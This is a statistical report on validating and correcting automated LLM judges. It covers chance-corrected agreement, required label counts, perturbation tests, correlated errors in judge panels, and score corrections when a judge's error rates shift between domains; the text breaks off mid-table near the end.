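Experts can disagree widely when they grade the same work. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, cites an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same exam were 6.5 points apart on average. An automated judge that differed from one of those graders by three points might be no worse than another human grader.

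Human mistakes also distort the judge's measured error rates, especially when bad responses are rare. Suppose 950 of 1,000 responses are acceptable, and a rater labels 95% of each kind correctly. The rater will mark about 48 of the bad responses as bad, along with about 48 of the good ones. Half of the "bad" labels are wrong, so a perfect judge would appear to have a specificity of only 50%, though its sensitivity would still look almost perfect. A second person should therefore check every response that the first marked as unacceptable, as well as a sample of the rest.

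### Why raw agreement misleads

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose a judge and a person agree on 85% of responses. If each passes half of them, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is 0.70. If each passes 82%, they would agree on about 70% by chance, and kappa is 0.49. The lower kappa reflects a real weakness, because the judge catches only 58% of the responses that the person fails, compared with 85% in the first case.

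However, kappa can also fall when the judge is no worse. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 has a kappa of 0.70 in a domain where half the responses are acceptable and 0.31 in one where 95% are. Someone comparing only the two kappas would conclude that the judge was much worse in the second domain, although its error rates are the same in both.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks and reported both percent agreement and kappa. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap of 34 to 41 percentage points to chance agreement.

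That can't be the whole explanation. The paper puts chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because a verdict can be A, B or a tie. By the formula above, 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.775, but the paper reports 0.48. The agreement figures leave out pairs that people called ties, while the kappas appear to include them. In the original MT-Bench study, GPT-4's agreement with people fell from 85% to 66% when ties and inconsistent verdicts were included, and 66% gives a kappa of 0.49. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from how ties are treated. The paper also gets the effect of balanced labels backwards, since they lower chance agreement.

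The warning about raw agreement still holds, but the study also shows how much a judge's performance can differ between domains. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively better. Its agreement with the labels fell from 84% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.6 had about the same agreement as Llama on MT-Bench but reached 96% on JudgeBench. A team that picked its judge using MT-Bench would have seen little sign of that difference.

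### What Youden's J adds

Youden's J avoids kappa's dependence on how common bad responses are. Collot and colleagues illustrate this with two judges tested on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% violated a policy. Here are their results, with acceptable responses as the positives:

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 85% | 85% | 76% | 0.61 |
| Judge B | 90% | 92% | 57% | 0.49 |

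Judge B is more accurate because most responses are acceptable and it rarely fails those, but it misses over 40% of the violations. A real difference of 10 points between two models would appear as about 6 points with Judge A and 5 with Judge B.

Collot and colleagues conclude that Judge A is the better choice for comparing models. Its advantage is smaller than you would expect from J, though, because its extra false alarms add noise. Judge A flags about 20% of the responses, compared with 12% for Judge B. When violations are this rare, the two judges would need almost the same number of responses to detect a small difference between models. Judge A would have a clearer advantage if violations were more common.

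J also doesn't show the direction of the errors. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 has a J of 0.55, and so does a judge with those values swapped. If 80% of responses are acceptable, the first judge passes 84% of them all and the second passes 49%. A judge whose errors shifted like this between two domains would keep the same J while its pass rate fell by 35 percentage points. J is useful for choosing a judge, but comparing domains requires sensitivity and specificity separately.

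### How many labels it takes

The number of labels needed depends on the size of the rate and on how precise the estimate has to be. For a rate r and a 95% interval that extends a distance d on either side, the usual approximation is:

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / d²

For a specificity near 0.8 and a margin of 10 points, n is about 61. These must all be truly bad responses, because specificity is measured only on bad responses. If 5% of responses are bad, an evaluator would have to label about 1,230 at random to find 61 bad ones. Halving the margin to 5 points would quadruple the number of responses to label, to about 4,900.

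Detecting judge shift takes more labels, because the estimates from both domains are uncertain. With 61 bad responses in each domain, the interval for the difference in specificity extends about 14 points either way. Reducing that to 10 points takes about 123 bad responses per domain. If 5% of responses are bad, finding that many means labeling about 2,460 randomly chosen responses in each domain.

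Sensitivity also has to be measured carefully, even though good responses are easy to find. When 95% of responses are acceptable, a 10-point error in specificity moves the pass rate by only half a point, while a 2-point error in sensitivity moves it by 1.9 points, which is large relative to the true failure rate of 5%. Estimating a sensitivity near 0.95 to within 2 points takes about 456 good responses.

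These numbers assume independent responses. Ten answers to the same prompt usually give the evaluator less information than ten answers to different prompts, so a sample with many repeated prompts needs to be larger.

### Labelling more of the likely failures

Stratified sampling can reduce the number of labels needed. The evaluator divides the responses into groups and labels a larger share of the responses in groups that probably contain more bad ones. Each label is then weighted by the number of responses in its group divided by the number labelled, to correct for the uneven sampling.

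An evaluator might form the groups using the judge's own verdicts. Suppose a domain has 10,000 responses, 500 of them bad, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The evaluator labels 300 of the responses the judge failed and 300 of those it passed.

| Judge's verdict | Responses | Labelled | Bad responses found | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 875 | 300 | About 137 | 2.9 |
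| Pass | 9,125 | 300 | About 3 | 30.4 |

Without weights, the judge seems to have caught 137 of 140 bad responses, a specificity of 98%. With weights, the 137 it caught represent about 400 bad responses and the 3 it missed represent about 100, so the correct specificity is about 80%. Sensitivity would also be wrong without weights, at about 65% instead of 95%.

But the weighted estimate depends heavily on those three missed responses. If the sample had contained one, the estimate would be 93%, and if it had contained six, it would be 69%. The 95% interval extends roughly 17 points either way, slightly wider than the 14 points from 600 random labels. Checking the responses the judge failed is a good way to learn how many are false alarms, but it provides little information about what the judge missed.

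A separate signal works better, such as a judge from another developer or a search for risky words. Suppose this screen flags 2,000 of the 10,000 responses, including 450 of the 500 bad ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. Labelling 400 flagged responses and 200 unflagged ones would estimate specificity to within about 10 points, with half the labels that random sampling needs. The screen doesn't have to be accurate, because the weights account for what it misses as long as the evaluator labels some unflagged responses, which the audit of safety judges did not do.

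The evaluator should form the groups separately in each domain. A screen that works well on medical advice may miss most of the bad responses in law, and weights from one domain would then be wrong in the other.

### The alternative annotator test

Error rates don't show whether the judge is good enough to replace one of the human raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test needs at least three raters, and they recommend 50 to 100 responses.

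1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each response, see whether the judge or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters. A tie counts as a win for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share of wins is higher than the rater's share minus a margin, called ε (epsilon).
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests.
5. Calculate the share of raters for whom the judge succeeded, called the winning rate. The judge passes if this is at least 0.5.

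The margin allows the judge to do slightly worse than a person because the judge is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. A larger margin makes the test easier to pass, so a judge gets the most leeway when it replaces experts. This makes sense financially, but it may be a poor choice in a field such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm.

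On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some form of prompt. The results often depended on the criterion, so an overall pass can hide a failure on one criterion. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape, such as whether the border was irregular.

Calderon and colleagues recommend running the test separately in each domain and correcting for all the comparisons together. Five domains with three raters each would require 15 comparisons. The evaluator can then report how many domains the judge passed in.

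A judge that passes in two domains may still compare them unfairly, because it could be slightly harsh in one and slightly lenient in the other while staying within the margin in both. A failure is also ambiguous, because the test has less power with fewer labels. A judge could pass in a domain with 150 labelled responses and fail in one with 40 even if it were equally good in both.

The original test compares the judge with individual raters, so each rater must label a reasonable number of responses. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to the many projects in which a large pool of people each label only a few. The test repeatedly draws a random set of responses with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the judge's verdict, and measures how agreement among them changes. By default, the judge passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement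 of more than 10%.

The test was applied to 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompt. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness. One image dataset had known correct answers, which allowed a direct check of the test. Of nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

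About 100 responses were often enough, but that figure comes from judges that had already passed with 300. Omar and colleagues also advise against using the test when agreement between people is below 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha. Below 0.1, even a model that answered at random sometimes passed, because there was so little human agreement for it to reduce. In the human-rights study, the law students' agreement on comprehensiveness was below that level, so a pass there would have meant very little.

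### A test case from German law

BenGER used the alternative annotator test on two kinds of output within one field. Nagl and colleagues selected 45 answers to 15 legal problems. For each problem, one answer came from a person working alone, one from a person using AI and one from a language model. Five reviewers shared the grading, with three assigned to each answer, and did not know who had written the answers. The author of each problem also graded the answers, but not blind, so the researchers left those grades out when measuring agreement between reviewers.

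Averaged over all answers, scores from the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, differed from the reviewers' mean by only 0.01 points out of 100. Its typical error on a single answer was about 11 points, while the reviewers' own grades for the same answer were 24 points apart on average.

The researchers then used the problem authors' grades as the reference and tested whether the judge matched them as closely as each reviewer did. On human-written answers, the judge did so for three of the five reviewers, a winning rate of 0.60, which is a pass. On model-written answers, its winning rate was 0.00.

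Validating this judge on human-written answers would not have revealed the failure. But the evidence of judge shift is weaker than it looks from the two numbers. There were only 15 model-written answers, so each reviewer graded nine on average, far fewer than the recommended 50 to 100. With so few, a judge can easily get a winning rate of zero because the test can't confirm any wins. The 95% interval for the main judge's winning rate ran from 0.15 to 0.95.

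The judge's correlation with the reviewers was also lower on model-written answers (0.64) than on human-written ones (0.76), and the winning rates of all six judges in the study fell on the model-written answers. However, the six judges graded the same 15 answers against the same human grades, so their results are not independent. The study gives a good reason to validate judges separately on model-written answers, but measuring the size of the change would take many more such answers.

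The margin of 0.20 used for the authors' grades is more lenient than the 0.15 used for the reviewers, although the paper describes it as stricter. The failure on model-written answers therefore came despite the easier test.

Nagl and colleagues also checked the judge's comparison between two groups of answers, which is often more informative than checking single scores. The judge scored answers written with AI help 15.7 points higher than unaided ones, and the blind reviewers, who graded a subset, found a gap of about 14 points. An evaluator with human labels from two domains can likewise calculate the difference between the domains from those labels alone and check whether the judge's difference is close to it.

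### Choosing a rating scale

Pass/fail labels make sensitivity and specificity easy to calculate, but many evaluations use numerical ratings. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one side is consistently more lenient. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100.

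The differences are small, and the best scale varied by task. It was 0 to 100 for judging whether two sentences had similar meanings and 0 to 10 for MT-Bench. With only 25 items per task, some of this variation could be chance, so the study is weak evidence for preferring 0 to 5 everywhere.

When the models rated the same items on different scales, their scores were nearly interchangeable for sentence similarity and toxicity, with intraclass correlations of about 0.95, but the correlation was only about 0.74 on MT-Bench. A change of scale between two domains could therefore shift the scores in a way that simple rescaling would not undo, which is a reason to keep the scale the same in every domain.

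The same score can mean different things in the two domains, even on a common scale. If the evaluator counts 4 or more as a pass, the human labels should show whether responses the judge scores 4 are acceptable in each domain.

### When experts legitimately disagree

Some responses have no single correct label. Two careful raters may read the same joke as harmless or insulting, depending on who they imagine is hearing it. Researchers usually make each rater choose one answer and then take the majority vote. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can make a reasonable judge look bad, because people and models may settle an ambiguous case in different ways.

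Suppose 70 of 100 responses are clearly acceptable, 10 are clearly unacceptable, and 20 could reasonably go either way. A judge gets all the clear cases right and passes the other 20. If the raters fail those 20 when they have to choose, the judge appears to catch 10 of 30 bad responses, a specificity of 33%. If they pass them, its specificity is 100%. The judge's verdicts are reasonable and identical in both cases, so a judge could appear much worse in one domain than another because the responses are more ambiguous or the raters more cautious.

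Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. For a pass/fail question, adding a third option, "either is reasonable," achieves the same thing. In their experiment, five commercial models judged whether online comments were toxic. The judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for ambiguity.

The evaluator still needs a rule for turning these answers into a pass rate. For example, a response might fail if at least half the raters consider "unacceptable" a reasonable answer. A children's service might use a lower threshold. Guerdan and colleagues treat this choice as a policy decision that no amount of data can settle. A fair comparison needs the same rule in both domains, and it helps to check whether the conclusion holds at a different threshold.

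An evaluator who already has a large set of forced choices may not need to relabel all of it. Raters could answer a random sample in both formats, which would show how often someone who chose "unacceptable" would also have accepted a pass. The evaluator could then use that rate to estimate how much of the remaining disagreement is ambiguity. The evaluator should do this separately for each domain, because raters may settle doubtful cases differently in law and in medicine.

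Raters can also disagree along group lines. Calderon and colleagues point out that the one rater who recognises a comment as hate speech often belongs to the group it targets, and a majority vote discards that person's label. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that followed the larger of two groups usually passed their test, although it did not represent the smaller group. They suggest running the test within each group, which requires at least three labels per response from every group. If a judge passes with one group of raters and fails with another, the evaluator should report both results, because a combined figure would depend on how many people from each group took part.

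## Testing the judge without human labels

Human labels are expensive, so it makes sense to rule out bad judges before paying for labels. An evaluator can check whether a judge contradicts itself, overlooks changes that plainly matter, or returns unusable scores, without knowing the right verdict on any real response. These checks can't measure the judge's error rates, because many combinations of true pass rate, sensitivity and specificity would produce the same observed pass rate.

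### Checking that the scores are usable

The easiest check is to look through the judge's output for missing, off-scale and constant scores. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) did this for an AI coach for dental hygiene students in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*. Five judges each scored 1,200 responses on seven criteria. Gemma-4-31B-it left out only 1.6% of its scores, but the gaps affected 10% of the responses and recurred when the researchers reran the judge. They also tended to fall on longer prompts, so a domain with long prompts would lose more scores than one with short prompts. GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response full marks for following instructions in four of the six test conditions, so those scores could not distinguish between responses.

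In the same study, 35 responses ran to the length limit, mostly with repeated, unrelated or invented text. On a relevance scale from 0 to 1, four judges scored these responses 0.37 to 0.55 lower than the complete ones. Granite-4.2-30B gave them 0.98, against 0.99 for the complete ones. DeShong and colleagues did not exclude a judge on this check alone, but a judge that rates stray text as relevant needs further examination.

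### Edit tests

An edit test changes a response in a known way and checks whether the judge's verdict changes when it should. Suppose a trial found that adults who took a drug had slightly fewer migraine attacks, and the criterion is that an answer must not claim more than this evidence supports. The original answer, "The drug may reduce migraine attacks in adults," should pass.

| Edit | New answer | Right verdict |
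|---|---|---|
| Word order | In adults, the drug may reduce migraine attacks. | Pass |
| Wider scope | The drug may reduce migraine attacks in adults and children. | Fail |
| Stronger claim | The drug reduces migraine attacks in adults. | Fail |

Stability is the share of harmless edits, like the first, after which the judge keeps its verdict. Responsiveness is the share of substantive edits, like the other two, after which it changes its verdict. If a judge keeps its verdict after 95 of 100 harmless edits and changes it after 32 of 100 substantive ones, its stability is 0.95 and its responsiveness 0.32. Neither number means much alone, because a judge that passes everything has perfect stability and no responsiveness, and one that reverses its verdict after every edit has the opposite.

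Responsiveness also limits Youden's J. When every original is acceptable and every substantive edit makes it unacceptable, J on those pairs is the share of verdicts that change from pass to fail minus the share that change from fail to pass, so J can't exceed responsiveness.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* measured stability and responsiveness for seven judges, using claims that did or did not go beyond their evidence. The researchers set each judge's pass mark so that its stability was at least 0.90. Stability averaged 0.945 and responsiveness 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the edits that should have changed their verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most responsive, at 0.56, and Llama 4 Scout the least, at 0.09. But Llama was the more stable of the two, so an evaluator who tested only stability would have chosen Llama.

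The judges detected 38% of the edits that widened a claim's scope and 26% of those that made it more certain. They detected only 21% of edits that removed a hedge such as "may". If bad answers in one field mostly exaggerate scope and bad answers in another mostly exaggerate certainty, the same judge will probably have lower specificity in the second field.

These figures probably understate how well judges perform in general. The edits were deliberately small, most of the judges were small, cheap models, and a judge could lower its score for a bad edit without the score crossing the pass mark. The study also tested only one criterion.

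Edit tests need some human work, because someone has to confirm what each edit did. In this study, three people checked the edits and confirmed 246 of the 288 that were supposed to change the verdict. They could not agree well enough on two kinds of supposedly harmless edit, both of which added length. One early problem was that the model writing the edits padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which make a new claim. Checking a few hundred edits still takes much less work than searching thousands of responses for rare bad ones.

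Public benchmarks supply ready-made labels, but surface features alone predict many of them. In the same study, the simple scorers that matched 67% of MT-Bench's human votes also matched 55% to 62% of the labels in three other public sets of paired answers, where guessing would match 50%. One of these sets, RewardBench, was designed to keep judges from scoring well by favouring long answers. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer was right about 60% of the time.

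### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan et al., 2026) describes a tool that automates many of these tests. RAND, a US research nonprofit, released it as open-source software in February 2026. The tool uses a language model to rewrite responses, either changing their layout, wording or length, or reversing their substance so that the correct verdict flips. It also resubmits unchanged responses, writes new ones to match each grade on a scale, and edits records of an AI agent's actions. People can review the rewritten material before it goes to the judges.

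The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on four benchmarks. The table covers three of them and shows the average share of verdicts that matched the expected one. FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety, HarmBench covers harmful requests more broadly, and PERSUADE contains school essays graded from 1 to 6.

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
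|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged response, resubmitted | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Layout changed (three versions) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrased | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Lengthened | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Substance reversed | 50% | 63% | – |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes generally hurt judges more than wording changes. The FORTRESS results are evidence against this, since paraphrasing lowered the judges' scores by 25 points and layout changes lowered them by at most 10. The essay results are only weak evidence for it, because the judges did no better on unchanged essays than on most of the reformatted ones. The judges' scores on essays are low partly because matching one of six grades is harder than matching a yes or no. An evaluator should therefore compare each edit test with a repeat test on the unchanged responses, using the same pass mark.

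The tests on these three benchmarks used only about ten responses each. If one judge gets five of ten right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 24% to 76%. The results show why a judge needs testing on each benchmark, but the samples are too small to rank the four judges.

The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet here, and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 of 32 edited records correctly. Claude passed 15 of the 16 acceptable records and caught 11 of the 16 violations, while Gemini passed 12 and caught 14. The evaluator should therefore report results for the two kinds of edit separately.

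### Repeat runs and prompt variants

A judge that gives different verdicts on the same response adds noise to every other test. In the seven-judge study, judges repeated their own grade on between 41% and 100% of items, depending on the judge, even with temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most responsive judge, had the lowest rate, at 41%. Random changes can look like responsiveness, but Haiku's pass/fail verdict changed after only 8% of harmless edits, so noise can explain only a small part of its 56% responsiveness.

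A consistent judge can also be biased. Norman and colleagues found that judges with very repeatable verdicts often had a severe position bias, favouring an answer because of where it appeared in the prompt. Repeat runs of a pairwise judge should therefore include one with the answers swapped. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that swapping the answers changed 32% of the verdicts of a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% of those of the larger MiniMax judges.

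Another test is to make small changes to the judge's instructions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, analysed such changes with item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here each response takes the place of a student, and each version of the judging prompt that of a question. Seven judges rated responses using an original prompt and versions of it with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms.

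The model gives the probability that a response will score at least k:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the response rather than the true pass rate, and it is the same for every version of the prompt. The threshold β_k is the quality at which a response has an even chance of scoring k or more, and α is how sharply the prompt separates better responses from worse ones. If a typo in the prompt makes the judge harsher, the thresholds rise while the estimated quality of the responses stays the same.

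Choi and colleagues derive two diagnostics from the fitted model. The first, prompt sensitivity, measures how much the spread of quality within each score varies between versions of the prompt, and should be below 0.10. The second, reliability, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between responses rather than measurement error, and should be above 0.7. On the relevance of summaries, GPT-4o met both standards, with a prompt sensitivity of 0.05 and a reliability of 0.92. On coherence, its reliability was 0.94 but its prompt sensitivity was 0.29, which points to a problem with the prompt. On factual consistency, Gemini 2.5 Flash met the standard for prompt sensitivity, at 0.07, but not for reliability, at 0.55. No judge met both standards on every criterion.

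The method can't show whether a judge and people mean the same thing by quality. It estimates θ from the judge's own ratings, so a steady preference for long answers would count as a real difference in quality. When judges rated images, their reliability was 0.80 to 0.96, yet their ratings had almost no correlation with people's. Reliability, like Krippendorff's alpha, also falls when the responses are all about equally good, so a lower figure in a new domain does not by itself mean that the judge is worse there.

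### What a panel of judges adds

Agreement among several judges doesn't guarantee that they are right, because they can share mistakes. In the human-rights study, the judges agreed with each other more than with the law students, and safety judges have been almost unanimously wrong.

Suppose three judges each give the right verdict on 800 of 1,000 responses. The accuracy of their majority vote depends on whether they make their mistakes on the same responses.

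| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority verdicts | 104 | 200 |
| Unanimous verdicts | 520 | 1,000 |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 8 | 200 |

If the judges' errors are independent, voting nearly halves the number of mistakes, and unanimous verdicts are wrong less than 2% of the time. If the judges all make the same errors, voting doesn't reduce mistakes, and unanimous verdicts are wrong 20% of the time. An evaluator without labels would see perfect agreement in the second case and might trust that panel more.

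A change in how much the judges' errors overlap can also create a false drop in the pass rate between domains. Suppose that in both domains, each judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 and 90% of the responses are acceptable. If the judges' errors are independent in the first domain and identical in the second, the panel's pass rate falls from about 82% to 74%.

Real panels fall between these extremes. One way to summarise the overlap is to convert a panel into an equivalent number of independent votes. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, that number is:

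effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right on 72% of items, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%) and well below the 94% predicted if errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the items included many on which people disagree. But even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes.

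Asking one model repeatedly usually adds even less. Yang and colleagues built juries from repeated runs of the same judge on LLMBar, a benchmark with deliberately misleading answers. The errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because a single vote was right less than half the time, five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. More generally, predictions that assumed independent errors typically missed the juries' accuracy by 8 or 9 points, while predictions that allowed for the correlation missed by less than 1. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

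Stronger judges do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. On RewardBench, the judges averaged 92% accuracy and their majority vote reached 93.3%, but the vote would have reached about 98% if their errors had been independent. On a set of safety preferences, the judges averaged 71% and the majority vote reached 68%, though with 300 pairs the small loss could be chance. The error correlations were 0.56 and 0.60, even though the judges came from three different companies.

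In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, a panel of 21 judge set-ups was worth only about 2.6 effective votes but still beat every judge in it. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt. In Kohli's panel, by contrast, the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. The number of effective votes can indicate overconfidence, but it can't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

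The overlap also affects significance tests. Hossain and colleagues found that counting every judge's vote as a separate observation produced a significant result in up to 28% of comparisons where counting each item once did not. Ten votes on each of 100 responses should therefore count as 100 observations.

An evaluator without labels can't measure how independent a panel's errors are, because calculating an error correlation requires knowing which verdicts are wrong. The evaluator can still see where the judges disagree. In Kohli's test, the majority was right on 91% of the unanimous items and 63% of the others, so split verdicts are a good place to add labels. A random sample of the unanimous verdicts still needs labels too, because the judges can all make the same mistake.

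### Running the tests in both domains

A test in one domain says little about a comparison between two, so the evaluator should run the same tests in both:

1. Take real responses from each domain and from every model under evaluation, and have specialists pick out acceptable ones to edit.
2. Make the same kinds of edit in both domains, and have the specialists confirm which ones change the right verdict.
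3. Run the judge on the original, the edited version and a repeat of the original, with the settings of the real evaluation.
4. Compare stability, responsiveness, repeat agreement and missing verdicts between the domains, separately for each kind of edit.

Suppose the judge changes its verdict after 70 of 100 substantive edits in the familiar domain and 45 of 100 in the new one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 to 38 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The next step is to read the pairs where the verdict stayed the same. If the judge passed both versions, it missed the fault, and if it failed both, it rejected a good answer.

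The edits may also be harder to spot in one domain than in another. Removing "may" from a medical answer can be a serious fault, while the same edit to a comment on a program may hardly matter. Comparing one kind of edit at a time helps, but it can't make the edits equally hard to spot across domains. For the same reason, the judge's error rates on edited responses aren't a sound basis for correcting its scores on real ones.

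A clear failure in either domain is a reason to repair or replace the judge before using its scores. Passing every test in both domains only makes the judge worth checking against human labels, because the edits cover only the faults someone thought to introduce. A judge could flag every missing hedge in a set of legal answers and still pass an answer that relies on a law repealed last year.

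## Correcting scores, and deciding whether a correction carries over to a new domain

Evaluators can use human labels to correct a judge's scores as well as to test the judge. If they know how often the judge passes bad responses and fails good ones, they can estimate the true pass rate from the judge's pass rate. Epidemiologists have long done this to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. But error rates measured in one domain may not hold in another, and a score corrected with the wrong rates can be further from the truth than the raw score.

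### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The observed pass rate is p = (1 − q0) + J·θ. Subtracting 1 − q0 and dividing by J gives the true rate:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening, and Lee and colleagues adapted it to automated judges. The evaluator estimates q0 and q1 from a calibration set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. The judge has to be better than chance, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

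In the false drop at the start of the report, a model gives acceptable responses 90% of the time in domains A and B, but its score falls from 86.5% to 75%. The judge's own error rates in B recover the truth:

(0.75 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.50 = 90%

Now suppose the evaluator has labels only from A and uses A's error rates in both domains. They correct A's score to 90%, but B's comes out too low:

(0.75 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85 = 76.5%

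The report would then show a drop of 13.5 points, which is worse than the 11.5 points in the raw scores. The correction also fails in the other opening example, where the model gets worse and the judge gets more lenient. The true rate in B is 80%, but correcting the raw score of 88.6% with A's error rates gives 92.5%.

Using error rates from one model or domain to correct scores on another is called shared calibration. When both scores get the same correction, q0 cancels out of the difference between them:

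corrected difference = (p_B − p_A) / J_A

Shared calibration therefore divides the whole observed difference by J, including any part caused by judge shift. This restores a difference that the judge had shrunk if the error rates are the same in both domains, but enlarges the error if they aren't. It can't correct a raw difference that is in the wrong direction, because the division never changes the sign.

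### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another approach, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It starts from the judge's average over all the responses and adds the average gap between people and the judge on a labelled sample:

θ = judge's mean + average of (human label − judge's verdict)

Suppose people label 300 randomly chosen responses from B and accept 270 of them, while the judge passes 225. The gap is 45 out of 300, or 15 percentage points, and adding it to the judge's 75% gives 90%. This correction doesn't require estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

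A tuned version, known as PPI++, decides how much to rely on the judge:

θ = human mean + λ × (judge's mean on the unlabelled responses − judge's mean on the labelled ones)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge's scores. The software picks the λ that makes the estimate most precise. For the judge in B, that λ is about 0.23.

### What each correction assumes

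The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the calibration set as on the responses being scored. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled responses are a random sample of the responses being scored, or that the evaluator has weighted them to represent those responses.

The difference matters when bad responses become more common. Suppose the judge keeps its error rates from A, but the share of acceptable responses falls from 90% to 60%. The judge's score will be 61%, which Rogan-Gladen corrects to exactly 60% using the old error rates. Adding the old prediction-powered gap of 3.5 points gives 64.5%, which is too high. Lee and colleagues showed this in simulations that held the true rate at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration data. Of the five methods they compared, only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased.

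That advantage holds only if the judge's errors depend solely on whether a response is acceptable. Earlier sections gave many reasons to doubt this, including differences in length, style, model and type of fault. The Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when the proportion of bad responses changes, but not when the kinds of bad response change.

Sometimes the evaluator can correct for whatever causes the judge's sensitivity to change between domains. In the earlier example of a judge that is harsher on long answers, sensitivity changes with the mix of lengths but stays the same within each length. Correcting the scores for short and long answers separately, then combining them in the new domain's proportions, would give the right result. This requires the evaluator to know that length is the cause, and specificity must also stay the same within each length group.

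Importance weighting generalises this idea by giving more weight to labelled responses from the old domain that resemble responses in the new one. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) works out the assumptions under which this recovers a valid calibration. The method worked on artificial shifts that met those assumptions but failed on natural changes of domain, and the paper traces the failure to how the method represented the text. Two responses can have similar representations and still differ in whatever misleads the judge.

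### How precise the corrected scores are

A correction can be right on average and still too imprecise to use. For Rogan-Gladen, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as:

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

Here n is the number of responses with only a judge's verdict, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of unacceptable and acceptable responses in the calibration set. The first term shrinks as the judge scores more responses, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. Halving J doubles the width of the interval through the division by J² alone, and the judge's lower accuracy widens it further by enlarging the other terms.

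The next table applies this to domain B, where the judge scored 10,000 responses and humans labeled a random sample of 300, marking 30 as "unacceptable". The true rate of acceptable responses is 90%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 75.0% | ±0.8 points |
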